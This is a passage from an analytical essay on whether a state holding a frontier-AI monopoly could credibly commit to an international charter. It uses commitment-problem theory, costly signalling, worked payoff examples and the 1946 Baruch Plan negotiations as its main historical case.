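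Outsiders had to work out what had happened from official notices. On December 2, three federal agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) covers both notices and adds that the companies did not name any affected algorithm in their statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

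For some time, two companies and one government knew about flaws in codes that much of the world relies on. A government with that knowledge might be able to read other countries' messages, or at least know which of its own to protect first. This advantage left other states dependent on Washington's willingness to warn them, but not defenseless. They can switch to the post-quantum standards without frontier AI of their own, although the attack on HAWK suggests that new encryption methods will need testing by strong models too. For the most sensitive orders, Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes known only to the sender and the receiver. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses them twice, no discovery in mathematics can break them.

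Anthropic and OpenAI also found the weaknesses independently, and they pointed out that labs outside the United States do research too. Anyone who hoped to keep the weaknesses secret had to expect a competitor to find them. A frontier AI monopolist would have much less reason to expect that and could wait far longer before warning anyone.

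## Why a monopolist's promise is hard to believe

The third step of the self-help argument is that the charter cannot bind the monopolist. A monopolist might sign in good faith while it still needs other states, then face a different choice years later, when it could ignore them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and a reason to break it. They developed the idea to explain wars, and it supports the third step better than simply noting that no court stands above states.

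### Bargains that fail with nothing hidden

If two states could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome at the start and save the lives and money the war would waste. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them and found that realists had not fully answered this. Under anarchy, nothing prevents a state from using force, but that does not explain why it would choose war over a settlement that would avoid these losses.

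Fearon explains war partly by hidden information. States know more than their rivals do about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to exaggerate both. But a commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. Expecting to meet every day for years would not help, because a man who has been killed cannot retaliate.

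*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that disputes over a prize that cannot be split, such as a throne or a holy site, are also commitment problems. Both rivals would be better off drawing lots, with odds that matched each side's chance of winning a war, than fighting. They don't draw lots because the loser could still start the war.

Fearon's main case is a state that is growing stronger. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's military power rise and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have wanted to prevent an attack by promising not to push harder, but in Fearon's view such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have pursued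 one. Fearon claims only that this fear probably made Berlin more willing to risk a world war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Austria's leaders could reason this way without expecting an invasion. Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. States outside a frontier AI monopoly might likewise fear decades of bad deals more than an attack. The distrust also does not depend on doubts about motives. In Fearon's model, unlike in Mearsheimer's theory, the two sides understand each other perfectly, and the temptation comes from the change in power. A monopolist that, like most governments, wanted only better terms for itself could not remove the distrust by being open about its aims.

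Signing a charter most resembles making a concession that itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the stronger position to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Finland lost more land than he had first demanded, but it kept its independence. A state that closed its own frontier AI program under a charter would likewise give up some of its ability to resist the next demand.

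Fearon mentions one remedy from the old European balance of power. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. A monopolist could similarly give outsiders chip factories or weapons. That would narrow the power gap only if those things still made much difference against frontier AI.

### How far and how fast power has to shift

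Powell set out the general mechanism. Two parties divide a set of benefits each year. Either can use force to lock in a share, force destroys part of the total, and the balance of power is changing. To avoid a fight, the side that is weak now but growing stronger must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could seize today. It can hand over some of this immediately and promise the rest. But the rival won't believe a promise that would leave the rising side with less than it could take by force once it is strong. If the immediate transfer and the believable promises add up to less than the rival could seize, the rival uses force while it still has the advantage.

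His simplest version has only two quantities. Let *d* be the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the amount by which waiting would reduce the declining state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ > d / (1 − d)

If a war would destroy 10 percent of what is at stake, a drop of just over 11 percentage points is enough to justify fighting. If it would destroy 30 percent, the drop must exceed 43 points. If it would destroy half, no drop is large enough, because a chance cannot fall by more than 100 points. The formula suggests that states might put up with a coming AI monopoly rather than fight a nuclear war over it. But refusing to sign a charter destroys much less than a war, so a far smaller loss of power could justify a refusal.

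The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory, and each piece of land that changes hands makes its new owner a little stronger. As long as each transfer shifts the balance only slightly, the states never fight. One keeps making demands just small enough for the other to accept. A monopoly that grew slowly might likewise meet no resistance as outsiders lost their position in small steps. A charter that required every other state to stop frontier work on a fixed date would instead shift power suddenly and give governments a clear moment to refuse.

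If Fearon is right about deterrence, a nuclear state may never face so large a shift in power. But leaders act on what they believe, as RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. If a government wrongly thought that a rival would soon be able to disarm it, the commitment problem would be as severe as if the danger were real.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that rivals would therefore see the project itself as a threat to their existence. A rival might attack data centers and chip plants before the work was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The paper takes this as a reason for states to agree that nobody will build superintelligence, and to allow inspections. States would then have to trust the inspections instead of a monopolist.

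### How overwhelming power weakens a promise

A commitment problem keeps the parties from reaching a better outcome that exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also points out that other countries need not object to the technology itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

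Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could give such a guarantee. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not do this. They want to prevent an attack by a frightened rival, not to design a charter, but a monopolist would have to make much the same promise.

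The power shift problem is that a promise made today has to govern conduct in a very different world. A government's behavior while others can retaliate is weak evidence of how it would behave when they cannot. Penalties also lose their force, since a $100 billion fine that would hurt any treasury now might hardly matter to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

The type shift problem is that the monopolist may change. Standard models give each state a fixed character, such as restrained or aggressive. Real governments lose elections, and leaders who wanted little when they had few options may want more when they have many. Patell and Guest express the danger in a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government has turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, *c* the cost to the other state of going to war beforehand, and *V* its loss if it is trampled.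 It will hold back only if

p ≤ c / V

If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, the other state will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance that its rival changes for the worse. That is a low limit for a decade with two or three elections. But if a state would be crushed in the war, the harm from fighting, *c*, is almost as large as the harm from being trampled, *V*, and the state will tolerate nearly any risk that its rival changes. Most middle powers would be in that position against a superpower.

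Power over other countries could also change politics at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to dominate foreign militaries would probably give the people who controlled it more power over their fellow citizens than democratic checks and balances could contain. The monopolist's courts, legislature and voters might then lose their influence at about the same time as foreign governments did, so outsiders could not rely on them to hold the monopolist to the charter.

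### Four kinds of costly signal

States often try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it, on the theory that a liar would not accept the cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these signals by when the cost is incurred and whether later conduct changes it. This scheme extends Fearon's from 1997, which had only two categories, sunk costs and tying hands.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | Example |
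|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a military base in an ally's country |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running that base year after year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only those who break their word pay | A public vow |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, those who keep their word get some back | Bomb shelters, which repay their cost if the state fights as it threatened to |

In Quek's experiments, every kind of signal made a state more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Most of these examples are about threats, but Patell and Guest examine whether the same signals could support a promise of restraint. They find that each signal is weaker when the signaler may gain overwhelming power.

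Tying hands works only if breaking the promise would hurt the monopolist more than dominance would benefit it. Voters may not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign rival, especially if they gain from it. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate in future, but this matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think the monopolist would still lose something by breaking its promise, since a country might prefer prospering among willing partners to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough on its own. An aggressive government can also make the same promise as a restrained one and wait to break it.

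Sunk costs work even less well as signals, because an aggressive state will spend more on them than a restrained one. Suppose the future monopolist would lose 2 in a war, and would gain 10 from dominance if it were aggressive but nothing if it were restrained. A restrained state will spend up to 2 on a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive state will spend up to 12, because the signal both prevents the war and lets it become dominant. The aggressive state will therefore match any signal the restrained state is willing to send, so outsiders learn nothing from seeing it.

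Installment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive state would regard yearly payments as part of the price of reaching dominance. Quek adds that some installments need a guarantee, because the state may stop paying. A monopolist's promise to give outsiders a share of its revenue every year would be as hard to enforce as the rest of the charter.

Reducible costs are the most promising of the four. The monopolist would give something up at the start, for example by placing assets in escrow with a third party, and recover it only by behaving well. This does not depend on voters or foreign goodwill. But the deposit has to be worth more than the monopolist could gain by exploiting its advantage, and if that gain is most of the world's future wealth, no government is likely to hand over enough. Quek's finding that even cheap signals of this kind help may not apply to a state on the verge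 of overwhelming power, which could easily afford to forfeit a small deposit.

All of this assumes the hardest case, in which everyone expects a decisive strategic advantage and fears the worst about its owner. Patell and Guest think real governments would be less certain. They might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, or that Washington would use it to trample them. If each had an even chance and the three were independent, the risk of being trampled would be one in eight, and modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then. A charter would remove some of this comfort by forbidding the work rivals would need to do to catch up.

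### A worked example

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how much trust a charter would require. Suppose a monopolist and an outsider share a value of 1 a year, in wealth, influence or both. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today.

If the monopolist keeps the charter, the outsider gets 0.4 a year, worth 4. If the monopolist breaks it from the second year, the outsider gets 0.4 once and 0.05 a year after that, worth 0.85. The outsider can also refuse to sign and try to build frontier AI itself, which lowers its total payoff by 0.5. Before that deduction, it gets 0.5 a year, worth 5, if it succeeds and 0.05 a year, worth 0.5, if it fails.

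The outsider should sign if it thinks the charter is likely enough to hold. With *K* for the value of a kept charter, *B* for the value of a broken one and *S* for the value of self-help, the lowest acceptable probability is

q = (S − B) / (K − B)

A great power with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at self-help has an expected payoff of 3.6, which is 4 from succeeding plus 0.1 from failing, minus the cost of 0.5. It should sign the charter only if it thinks the charter is at least 87 percent likely to hold. A middle power with a 20 percent chance of success expects only 0.9 from self-help, so it should sign if it thinks the charter is at least 2 percent likely to hold.

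But a monopolist would not offer the middle power such good terms. If the middle power refuses, the monopolist expects 8.6 of the total 10, because the attempt at self-help will probably fail. It would therefore give up no more than 1.4, or 0.14 a year. At that share, the charter is worth 1.4 to the middle power if kept and 0.59 if broken, so the lowest acceptable probability that it will be kept rises to about 38 percent. The great power's position barely changes, because the monopolist would concede up to 0.41 a year to win it over.

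| | Great power | Middle power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that self-help succeeds | 80% | 20% |
| Value of self-help | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Trust needed at 0.4 a year | 87% | 2% |
| Most the monopolist would concede | 0.41 a year | 0.14 a year |
| Trust needed at that share | 85% | 38% |

The great power's column shows Powell's mechanism. Suppose the great power is sure that the monopolist will cheat from the second year, and the monopolist offers it everything in the first year to compensate. The great power would receive 1 in the first year and 0.05 a year afterwards, worth 1.45 altogether, much less than the 3.6 it expects from self-help. Without trust, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one that held.

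The middle power does not need to trust the monopolist. It has little power left to lose, so it can sell its right to refuse for cash. A payment of 0.45 in the first year, followed by 0.05 a year, is worth 0.9 to it, exactly as much as self-help. The monopolist would be happy to pay slightly more, because it would lose 1.4 if the middle power refused. The middle power would have no promise to worry about, because the monopolist would already have paid.

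A realist could object that valuing the permanent loss of independence at 0.05 a year understates a catastrophe. But failed self-help ends in the same catastrophe. The worse that outcome is made in the example, the more the state's choice depends only on which course is less likely to lead to it. The trust the great power needs then falls towards 78 percent, and the trust the middle power needs settles at about 11 percent, whatever share the charter offers. The rule against staking survival on an unenforceable promise therefore does not decide the choice for a state that would be staking its survival either way.

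The strength of the self-help argument thus depends on what a state could achieve without the monopolist. A state that can probably build frontier AI has good reason to demand near-certainty that the monopolist will keep its promise before giving up the attempt, while one that probably cannot might reasonably sign a charter even if it expects the monopolist to break it. A weak middle power can also expect worse terms, because the monopolist doesn't need to offer it much. If it could improve its chance of success, for example by pooling its efforts with others, it could ask for better terms and would need more trust before accepting them.

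### Changing governments, hidden odds and voluntary restraint

In the example, the monopolist decides only once, in the second year, whether to keep its word. A real monopolist would have to decide again every year, often under new leaders. If the charter offers 0.4 a year and faces the same risk of collapse every year from the second on, the great power should refuse once that risk exceeds about 1.4 percent. That limit amounts to roughly a 13 percent chance of betrayal over a decade, and staying within it would be demanding for any government's foreign policy. The middle power, with its 0.14 a year, could accept a risk of about 14 percent every year.

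Both sides in the example also agree on the outsider's chances, but in reality they might not. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at even. Japan could not correct Russia's overconfidence without revealing how it planned to fight. AI programs are similarly easy to misjudge, because satellite photographs of a data center don't show which algorithms are running in it. If the outsider put its chance of success at 80 percent and the monopolist put the outsider's chance at 20 percent, the outsider would demand at least 0.36 a year and the monopolist would offer at most 0.14. They would fail to agree even if a court could enforce the charter perfectly.

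The example treats the cost of self-help as a single payment, but states in an arms race pay every year. Powell notes that a state may prefer a war to the endless expense of deterring one. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to either war or some form of dictatorship. Recurring costs make self-help less attractive, and therefore the charter easier to accept.

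Proponents of a monopoly would object most that the example leaves out the danger of the race itself. Suppose that refusing the charter also carried a one-in-five chance of an AI that nobody controls and that leaves everyone with nothing, while a monopoly carried no such risk. The great power's expected value from self-help would fall from 3.6 to 2.78, and it should sign at 61 percent instead of 87. The example also assumes a fixed total. If a monopoly made the world ten times richer, a cheated outsider's 0.05 share would be worth 0.5 a year, as much as successful self-help brings it in the example, though Waltz's worry about dependence would remain.

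The arithmetic doesn't determine how likely the monopolist is to keep its word. Fearon's and Powell's models assume that a state will use whatever bargaining power it has. Patell and Guest allow for a restrained state that gains nothing from dominating others, and such a state would honor the charter even if nobody could force it to. Its leaders might think conquest wrong, its officials and engineers might refuse to take part in a betrayal, or it might gain more from free trading partners than from frightened ones. These motives could perhaps reassure a middle power that needs to be 38 percent confident, but a great power that needs 85 percent would have to believe that they would outlast every change of government.

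## The 1946 plan for an international atomic monopoly

In 1946 the Soviet Union faced much the same choice as the great power in the example. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed that an international body take over the dangerous parts of the technology from every country, including itself. The proposal is the closest precedent for a charter on frontier AI because the country making it held a monopoly.

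### Owning the plants instead of inspecting them

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The consultants presented their plan in March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

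The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a system in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check that it keeps its word. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owners intended. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as instruments, and few good scientists would want the job. The most damaging problem would be suspicion, because a country that feared its neighbors were cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

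The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would itself carry out all the dangerous work, including uranium mining, the production of bomb material and research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run small research reactors and other safer projects under license. The Authority's monopoly on dangerous work would make cheating much easier to recognize, because any national uranium mine, for example, would be illegal whatever its purpose. A charter that reserved frontier AI for one developer would have the same advantage, since inspectors who found another frontier project would not need to determine its purpose to know that it broke the rules.

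A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the Authority could not defend them and that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed a "strategic balance", in which the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. A seizure would then be a warning to everyone that the government responsible was preparing for war. That government would still need time to make bombs, during which other countries could take over the plants on their own soil. To lengthen the delay, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

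The strategic balance is a serious answer to the self-help argument because it doesn't require anyone to trust the charter. If the agreement collapsed, a country with plants on its territory could provide for its own security. The consultants also accepted the realist complaint about the existing situation. They wrote that while all the plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programs of their own.

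But the balance would have protected some countries better than others. A country without a plant would have depended on those that had one. The Soviet Union would also have cared about how many plants were in countries friendly to the United States, since those countries might act together if the plan broke down. Even with an equal number of plants, the United States would have had more skill, because its engineers had already built bombs and Soviet engineers had not.

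### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

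Baruch's speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added punishment. The consultants had relied mainly on early warning, but Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure" penalties for having a bomb, seizing a plant or interfering with the Authority's work. Under the United Nations Charter, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China could each veto such penalties in the Security Council. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic agreement.

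Removing the veto was an attempt to answer the first step of the self-help argument, that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. But it would not have created such an authority. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, other countries could punish it only by going to war or threatening to, and they could do that with or without a vote. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance.

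Baruch was also more explicit about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after countries had agreed on a control system, put it into operation and set up punishments. The original report had left the schedule to negotiation, though Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop production at any particular time. Barnard and his colleagues had also assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this assurance.

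The United States, which held the atomic monopoly, was itself reasoning from self-help when it refused to disarm first and rely on a Soviet promise. Baruch said that before a country gives up "winning weapons it must have more than words to reassure it". Yet the American plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory first and trust the United States to disarm later.

### The Soviet objections

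Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and work out the details of control later. The treaty would require them to destroy all existing bombs within three months of ratifying it, according to a US government summary posted by ICAAD, a human rights organization. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. The United States would have given up its bombs in exchange for a promise that nobody could enforce, which was the arrangement the consultants had rejected.

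Gromyko's main objection to the American plan was that it prolonged the American monopoly. In a February 1947 speech printed in the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he called the plan "one-sided" and said it put off a ban on the bomb indefinitely. He also accused the United States of using continued bomb production to apply political pressure. The Americans had exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. Gromyko's objection corresponds to the third step of the self-help argument, that the charter cannot bind the monopolist. The American plan had a commitment problem because the Soviet Union would have given up its uranium and its secrecy while the United States still had bombs, and nothing would then have forced the Americans to complete the last stage.

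Gromyko also feared a hostile majority. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), a New Zealand newspaper report of his speech on March 5, quotes him as saying that the majority on the control body might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill. He would not hand over the fate of the Soviet economy to such a body. This matches the fourth step, that no state may stake its survival on a promise nobody can enforce, if survival includes control over one's own affairs. But it complicates the first step, because realists usually complain that there is no authority above states, whereas Gromyko feared creating one that his opponents would run.

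The Soviet objection to inspection was also partly about autonomy. Gromyko said that unlimited access to factories would interfere in a country's internal affairs. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he had argued in July 1946 that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. The Soviet Union also had a military reason for secrecy, which corresponds to the second step of the self-help argument, that a state without the technology is defenseless. American planners knew so little about Soviet industry that they relied heavily on captured German aerial photographs to choose their targets. Inspectors would have supplied the missing information while the United States was still the only country with bombs.

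It is hard to tell how far these objections explain the Soviet refusal. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, points out that Stalin had already started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Papers from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely, but Holloway does not think this means they wanted an agreement. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack the plan and offer a respectable alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

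The Americans may not have been much more sincere. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it once had for international control. The paper calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that mistrust, conflicts of interest around the world and other causes were more than enough to produce it, so a better charter might have failed too.

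### The vote and the Soviet bomb

On December 30, 1946, the Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The result gave some support to Gromyko's fear of a hostile majority, since his only ally on a commission of twelve was a country under Soviet control. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, though debate continued into 1948.

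The vote fits the earlier example fairly well. The Soviet Union had a good chance of building a bomb and refused to support the plan. Most of the countries that voted in favor, such as Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, had little prospect of building one, so they had little to give up. Britain fits less well. It voted for the plan, but in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, a few months after the US Congress had cut off most atomic cooperation. So a state's signature on a charter is weak evidence that it has entrusted its security to anyone else.

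The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, because spies had supplied the design. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953. The government scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had been more accurate. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they warned during the war that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years.

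### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

For four years the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet Union had no enforceable promise that the United States would not attack, yet the United States neither destroyed nor disarmed it. This seems to count against the fear behind the self-help argument, but how strongly depends on whether the United States was unable to attack successfully or unwilling to try.

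The simplest explanation is that the United States had very few bombs. In 1982 the historian David Alan Rosenberg published the official stockpile figures for the first years, and the government later released the figure for 1949.

| Date | American bombs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | The war with Japan had just ended |
| Mid-1946 | 9 | Baruch presented his plan |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | The plan was already dead |
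| Mid-1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin |
| 1949 | About 170 | The Soviet Union tested a bomb |

Even these numbers overstate American strength. Rosenberg found that the bombs of the period were stored in pieces, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them. The Harmon report, an American military study from May 1949, considered a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States did not have 133 bombs until that year, and before then it could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union but could not have disarmed it.

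The Soviet army was another obstacle. The United States had demobilized quickly after the war, and Western governments believed that Soviet forces could overrun much of Europe. The Harmon report concluded that the bombing would not seriously impair their ability to do so. The Soviet Union could therefore deter an American attack by threatening countries the United States wanted to protect, even if it could not reach American cities. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that Western estimates had exaggerated the strength of the Soviet army, much of which was understaffed and busy with occupation duties, but American leaders acted on what they believed at the time.

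Many Americans also thought that starting such a war would be wrong. The Acheson-Lilienthal report mentions the country's historical reluctance to begin aggressive wars, although a Soviet official had little reason to rely on it for his country's safety. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control, which would have meant using the existing American monopoly to impose an international one. Truman never adopted such a policy, and in 1948 he refused to transfer the bombs from civilian custody to the armed forces.

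The shortage of bombs is probably enough to explain American restraint until 1948. The Soviet army better explains the restraint of 1949, when the stockpile had grown. Moral reluctance is the hardest to measure, because the United States never had to choose between its scruples and an easy victory. The early 1950s provide some evidence for it. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, yet in 1954 the Eisenhower administration considered preventive war and formally rejected it. But Soviet bombs could by then reach America's allies, so victory would not have been easy.

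The monopoly did not even give the United States its way in smaller disputes. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Washington sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped for atomic weapons, and the United States supplied the city by airlift. In his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway argues that Stalin refused to look intimidated because he expected the Americans to use the bomb for pressure. The atomic monopoly did not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, so the second step of the self-help argument was false of the Soviet Union in the 1940s. American restraint in the face of real resistance is weak evidence of how a monopolist would act if no one could resist it.

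### How far the parallel with AI holds

The dispute over who should give something up first would probably return with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that draw lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan, including work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. If the United States offered to place frontier AI under a charter but kept its own systems until the controls were working, China could make almost the same complaint that Gromyko did.

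AI offers a weaker physical basis for control than atomic energy did. The consultants thought atomic energy could be controlled because producing it on a large scale required uranium, so an authority that controlled uranium would control everything else. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) also contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which it describes as a well-defined set of techniques using specific, unevenly distributed materials. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they have many ordinary uses, and a finished AI system is a file that someone can copy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI.

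A state that refused the charter could benefit from how easily AI systems can be copied. Soviet spies stole the design of a bomb, but Soviet industry still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who stole an AI system's weights would have the finished product. The spy's country would still need enough chips to run the system, and would fall behind again unless it could improve the system.

The strategic balance would be harder to reproduce, even if the monopolist placed its data centers in several countries. Baruch estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant would need up to a year to make a bomb, and less if it had prepared in secret. He assumed that no government would start a war with only one bomb. A country that seized a data center already running a frontier system might be able to use the system the same day, so others would have much less time to respond.

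A lead may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. The Soviet Union could end its weakness with a modest arsenal, even though the American one was much larger. A state that reached the AI frontier of four years earlier might still be too far behind the monopolist for that to matter.

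## The institutionalist reply: how rules can restrain a dominant power

Governments keep thousands of agreements on trade, shipping and air travel, although nobody could force them to. Institutionalists, the realists' main rivals on this question, credit the rules. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted the realist picture of self-interested states under anarchy, but argued that such states would still create international institutions, meaning agreed rules and often an organization to run them. Good rules change what a state gains and loses by cheating, so it keeps its word out of self-interest. If the same is true of a frontier AI monopolist, the charter could bind it without an enforcer, and the third step of the self-help argument is false.

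Mearsheimer (1994) replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* why, if that were true, major governments would spend so much money and prestige on them.

### Repetition, inspection, linkage and reputation

Keohane began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Players who meet only once will both cheat. But if players expect to meet again and care enough about the future, they can lose more in later rounds by cheating than they gain now. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future. A player can exploit it with tit for tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then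 copying the other player's last move.

The hypothetical monopolist and outsider who share a value of 1 a year show how much this depends on retaliation. Under a charter that gives the outsider 0.4, the monopolist gets 0.6 a year, worth 6 in total. Suppose it gets 0.95 in the year it cheats, and the outsider retaliates every year after that. Cheating leaves the monopolist worse off if retaliation holds it to about 0.56 a year, since 0.95 now and 0.56 a year afterwards are together worth slightly less than 6. The outsider therefore has to take away about two fifths of what the monopolist would get each year by cheating without retaliation, but it doesn't have to ruin the monopolist.

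If the outsider cannot retaliate at all, cheating is worth 9.5. The shadow of the future then encourages cheating, because a patient monopolist has more to gain from a permanent advantage than an impatient one. Keohane recognized that cooperation depends on the other side's willingness to retaliate. Against "a saint or a patsy", he wrote, "it may pay to be a bully". He also observed that governments can usually stop cooperating when they discover that a partner is cheating, and that this discourages cheating much as repetition does. A state that has closed its frontier AI program under a charter could not reopen it so easily.

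Mearsheimer thinks this problem limits the theory to economics. A government that loses out in a trade dispute can raise its own tariffs the next year, but military affairs carry the danger of what the political scientist Charles Lipson called "swift, decisive defection". As with Fearon's gunslingers, the victim might not survive to retaliate.

Inspections and reporting rules make retaliation more effective by revealing cheating early. If the monopolist in the example could hide its cheating for five years, the outsider would then have to hold it to about 0.36 a year instead of 0.56. If it could hide its cheating for ten years, no retaliation would be enough, because ten years of gains from cheating would be worth more than keeping the charter forever.

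Keohane and Martin argue that their theory applies to security as well as trade mainly because institutions provide information. Realists expect states to prepare for the worst because they cannot tell what others intend, so realists should value an institution that reduces this uncertainty. In the early years of a monopoly, inspectors could show other governments how fast its lead was growing, while those governments could still object. The inspectors might go on reporting accurately after the lead became overwhelming, but by then foreign governments could do little with the reports, though the monopolist's own voters might still be able to act on them.

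A third mechanism, issue linkage, lets a state that suffers in one area retaliate in another. Martin studied how Britain persuaded its European partners to maintain sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982 by making concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy. The Community made this exchange easier to arrange. Mearsheimer objected that nobody had much fear of cheating, that the parties gave up little, and that the United States cooperated with Britain without belonging to the Community. The Netherlands could similarly link its exports of chipmaking machines to the monopolist's good behavior, but only until the monopolist could make the machines itself.

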